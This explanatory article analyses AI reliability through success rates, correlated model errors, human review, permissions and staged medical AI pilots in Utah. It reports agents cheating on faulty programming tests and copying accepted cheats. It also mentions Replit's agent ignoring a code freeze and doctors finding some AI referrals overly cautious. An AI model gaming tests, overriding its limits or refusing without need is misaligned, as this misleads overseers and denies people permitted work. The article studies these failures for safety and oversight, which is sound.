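*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

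A 96% success rate means one failure in 25 attempts, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift at one attempt a minute. If the 96% applies to single brackets, all ten brackets in a container would be right only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made. If it succeeded in 24 of 25, the true rate could be from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would narrow that range to 95–97%.

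A 4% failure rate may be fine if the usual failure is an empty slot that a worker can fill in a few seconds. The same rate is much worse if the wrong bracket ends up in a car. It also applies only to this job. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model took a hanging mug down and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time.

### Retrying, and declining when unsure

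Retrying requires a checker that can detect failures. If an agent fails 10% of the time at random, and the checker accepts one bad result in ten and never rejects a good one, retrying until a result passes gives a correct result about 98.9% of the time.

Retrying can backfire when a failure is systematic. If the agent always fails on a particular task, every retry gives the checker another chance to accept a bad result. If the checker has a 10% chance of doing so each time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it has accepted a bad result is 27% after three tries and 65% after ten. It is therefore safer to allow only a few retries and then pass the task to a person. Retrying is also dangerous for some actions. For example, an agent that times out just after sending a payment may send it again.

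Declining tasks helps only if the system can tell which ones it is likely to get wrong. If an agent that would get 90 of 100 tasks right hands a random 20 to a person, it will get about 72 of the other 80 right, which is still 90%. If the 20 include eight of its ten failures, it will get 78 of the other 80 right, or 97.5%. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested did little better than random selection at picking out their failures.

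Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah for 191 common drugs and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. According to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months and referred the other 28%. Doctors who reviewed the referrals considered 31% of them overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest. So of every 100 requests, the AI referred about nine unnecessarily and recommended six or seven renewals that the first doctor to review them questioned.

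When one doctor asked for more information, a second doctor usually disagreed, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would question.

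Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. That figure was a poor guide to how often doctors would agree with the AI's prescription renewals. Renewing a prescription is a different task, so the fall to 91% doesn't mean that the system got worse.

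### When two systems make the same mistake

If two safeguards each miss 10% of failures independently, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same failures, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, the share that both miss is

f² + r × f(1 − f),

where f is the miss rate of each safeguard and r is the correlation between their misses. With f at 10% and r at 0.39, both miss 4.5%. The second safeguard then stops just over half of what the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

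A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that average among nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of models. The answer was about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

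The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But people rarely know in advance which model will be best, and on the first set the vote beat the average model, which was right about 67.5% of the time. Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and those people disagreed with one another on many of the questions.

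Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the votes of five models were worth about as much as 1.6 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

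*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Customers who buy from two suppliers may therefore get much less redundancy than they expect.

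Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer the test marks as a mistake. That could also help explain why accurate models agree more often. The questions are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since Kohli found correlated errors without relying on a conventional answer key.

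Voting among several runs of one model has a narrower use, because it removes only random errors and rarely suits tasks with irreversible actions.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

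Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass that test. They could instead submit correct code or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

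If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent saw that the system had accepted the first one's cheat, it might cheat 94% of the time, and both would then cheat in about 6.6% of cases (0.07 × 0.94). The 7% and 94% rates come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that contact between agents could remove nearly all the benefit of having two.

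In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but its rejections did not stop other agents from copying the cheats. After seeing a teammate's cheat, 59 of 172 agents cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better in a related test. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

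These results depend on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

### How well people catch rare errors

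People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, their help will shrink as the system improves:

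| Outputs with an error | Errors the reviewer misses | Outputs with an error after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

Review cuts errors by a factor of 14 in the first row but only by a factor of about three in the last. The exact numbers may not carry over from searching pictures to reading contracts. Airports deal with this problem by inserting artificial images of weapons into some X-ray scans. A company could likewise insert known mistakes into an AI system's work to keep reviewers alert and measure how many mistakes they miss.

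Reviewers may also defer to the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions were not rare, so the experiment measures deference more than inattention.

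A reviewer without expert knowledge may have little basis for judging whether a model's answer is correct. Manrique and colleagues found that models whose written answers seemed most relevant to a legal question tended to be less correct. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were right, and the others were the wrong rule or did not exist. Looking up every citation would catch many of these mistakes, but the time it takes reduces the benefit of using the model.

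### Limits on actions, monitoring and rollback

Sometimes nobody can estimate how likely a failure is. For example, too many factors can lead to an aircraft evacuation. For equipment such as emergency exits, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) therefore accepts specific design features or tests instead of a calculated probability.

The same approach suits many AI agents. A company may not know how often its agent will try to delete a database, but it can withhold permission to do so. This limit works equally well against random and systematic failures if the software around the model enforces it. A written instruction, like the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored, is much weaker. But engineers have to think of the dangerous action beforehand, and an agent with too few permissions may be useless. Many teams already limit their agents to a few steps before a person has to intervene.

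Rollback reduces the harm from each failure by making the action reversible. Princeton University considers it especially important where nobody reviews an agent's work. But someone has to notice the failure before other work depends on it, and rollback can't undo the disclosure of a patient's confidential records once strangers have read them.

Monitoring often relies on samples, which are poor at finding rare errors. If a system handles 1,000 cases a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who reads a random 10% of the cases has about a 10% chance of seeing any mistake that month. Monitoring is better at detecting a sudden deterioration. If the error rate rises to 5%, the same sample will almost certainly include several mistakes. Princeton University recommends repeating reliability tests regularly, since an update can make a model less consistent even if its accuracy improves.

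### Staged release in Utah

Utah is testing a system that combines several of these measures. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. It can choose only from approved treatments for the skin, not pills, and does not handle severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm from a bad prescription. The one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

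Doctors will review fewer prescriptions as the pilot proceeds. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Stage | Review | Upper limit on the error rate if doctors find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
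| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month and every case with a side effect or escalation | Depends on the size of the sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes slightly different arrangements, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements in 100 cases would put the upper limit on the true disagreement rate at about 10%, and 25 in 500 would put it at about 7%. The limits of 3% and 0.6% therefore apply to serious adverse events, if doctors learn of all of them, but not to ordinary disagreements.

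The first 100 cases can expose a poor system but can't reliably expose one that is slightly substandard. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would meet the 95% target about 79% of the time, compared with 44% for a true rate of 94% and 6% for a true rate of 90%. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because reviewers can disagree with each other, as Doctronic's did.

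A 0.6% limit on serious harm may be reasonable for acne creams, because the treatments are well understood and the actual risk is probably much lower. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The Doctronic pilot excludes injectable drugs, which its co-founder describes as a deliberate safety decision.

Doctors and lawyers have objected to how Utah introduced the pilots. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board demanded the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

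### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their working lives. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate, but developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware that they might rely on it too much. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

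The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and to document the conditions in which that evidence may not hold, but leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. Researchers at Princeton University argue that the framework does not fully cover failures that happen without an attacker. They want NIST to develop standard tests with repeated runs, and guidance on how much reliability each use requires.

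Companies may be liable for failures even without an AI-specific law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger.
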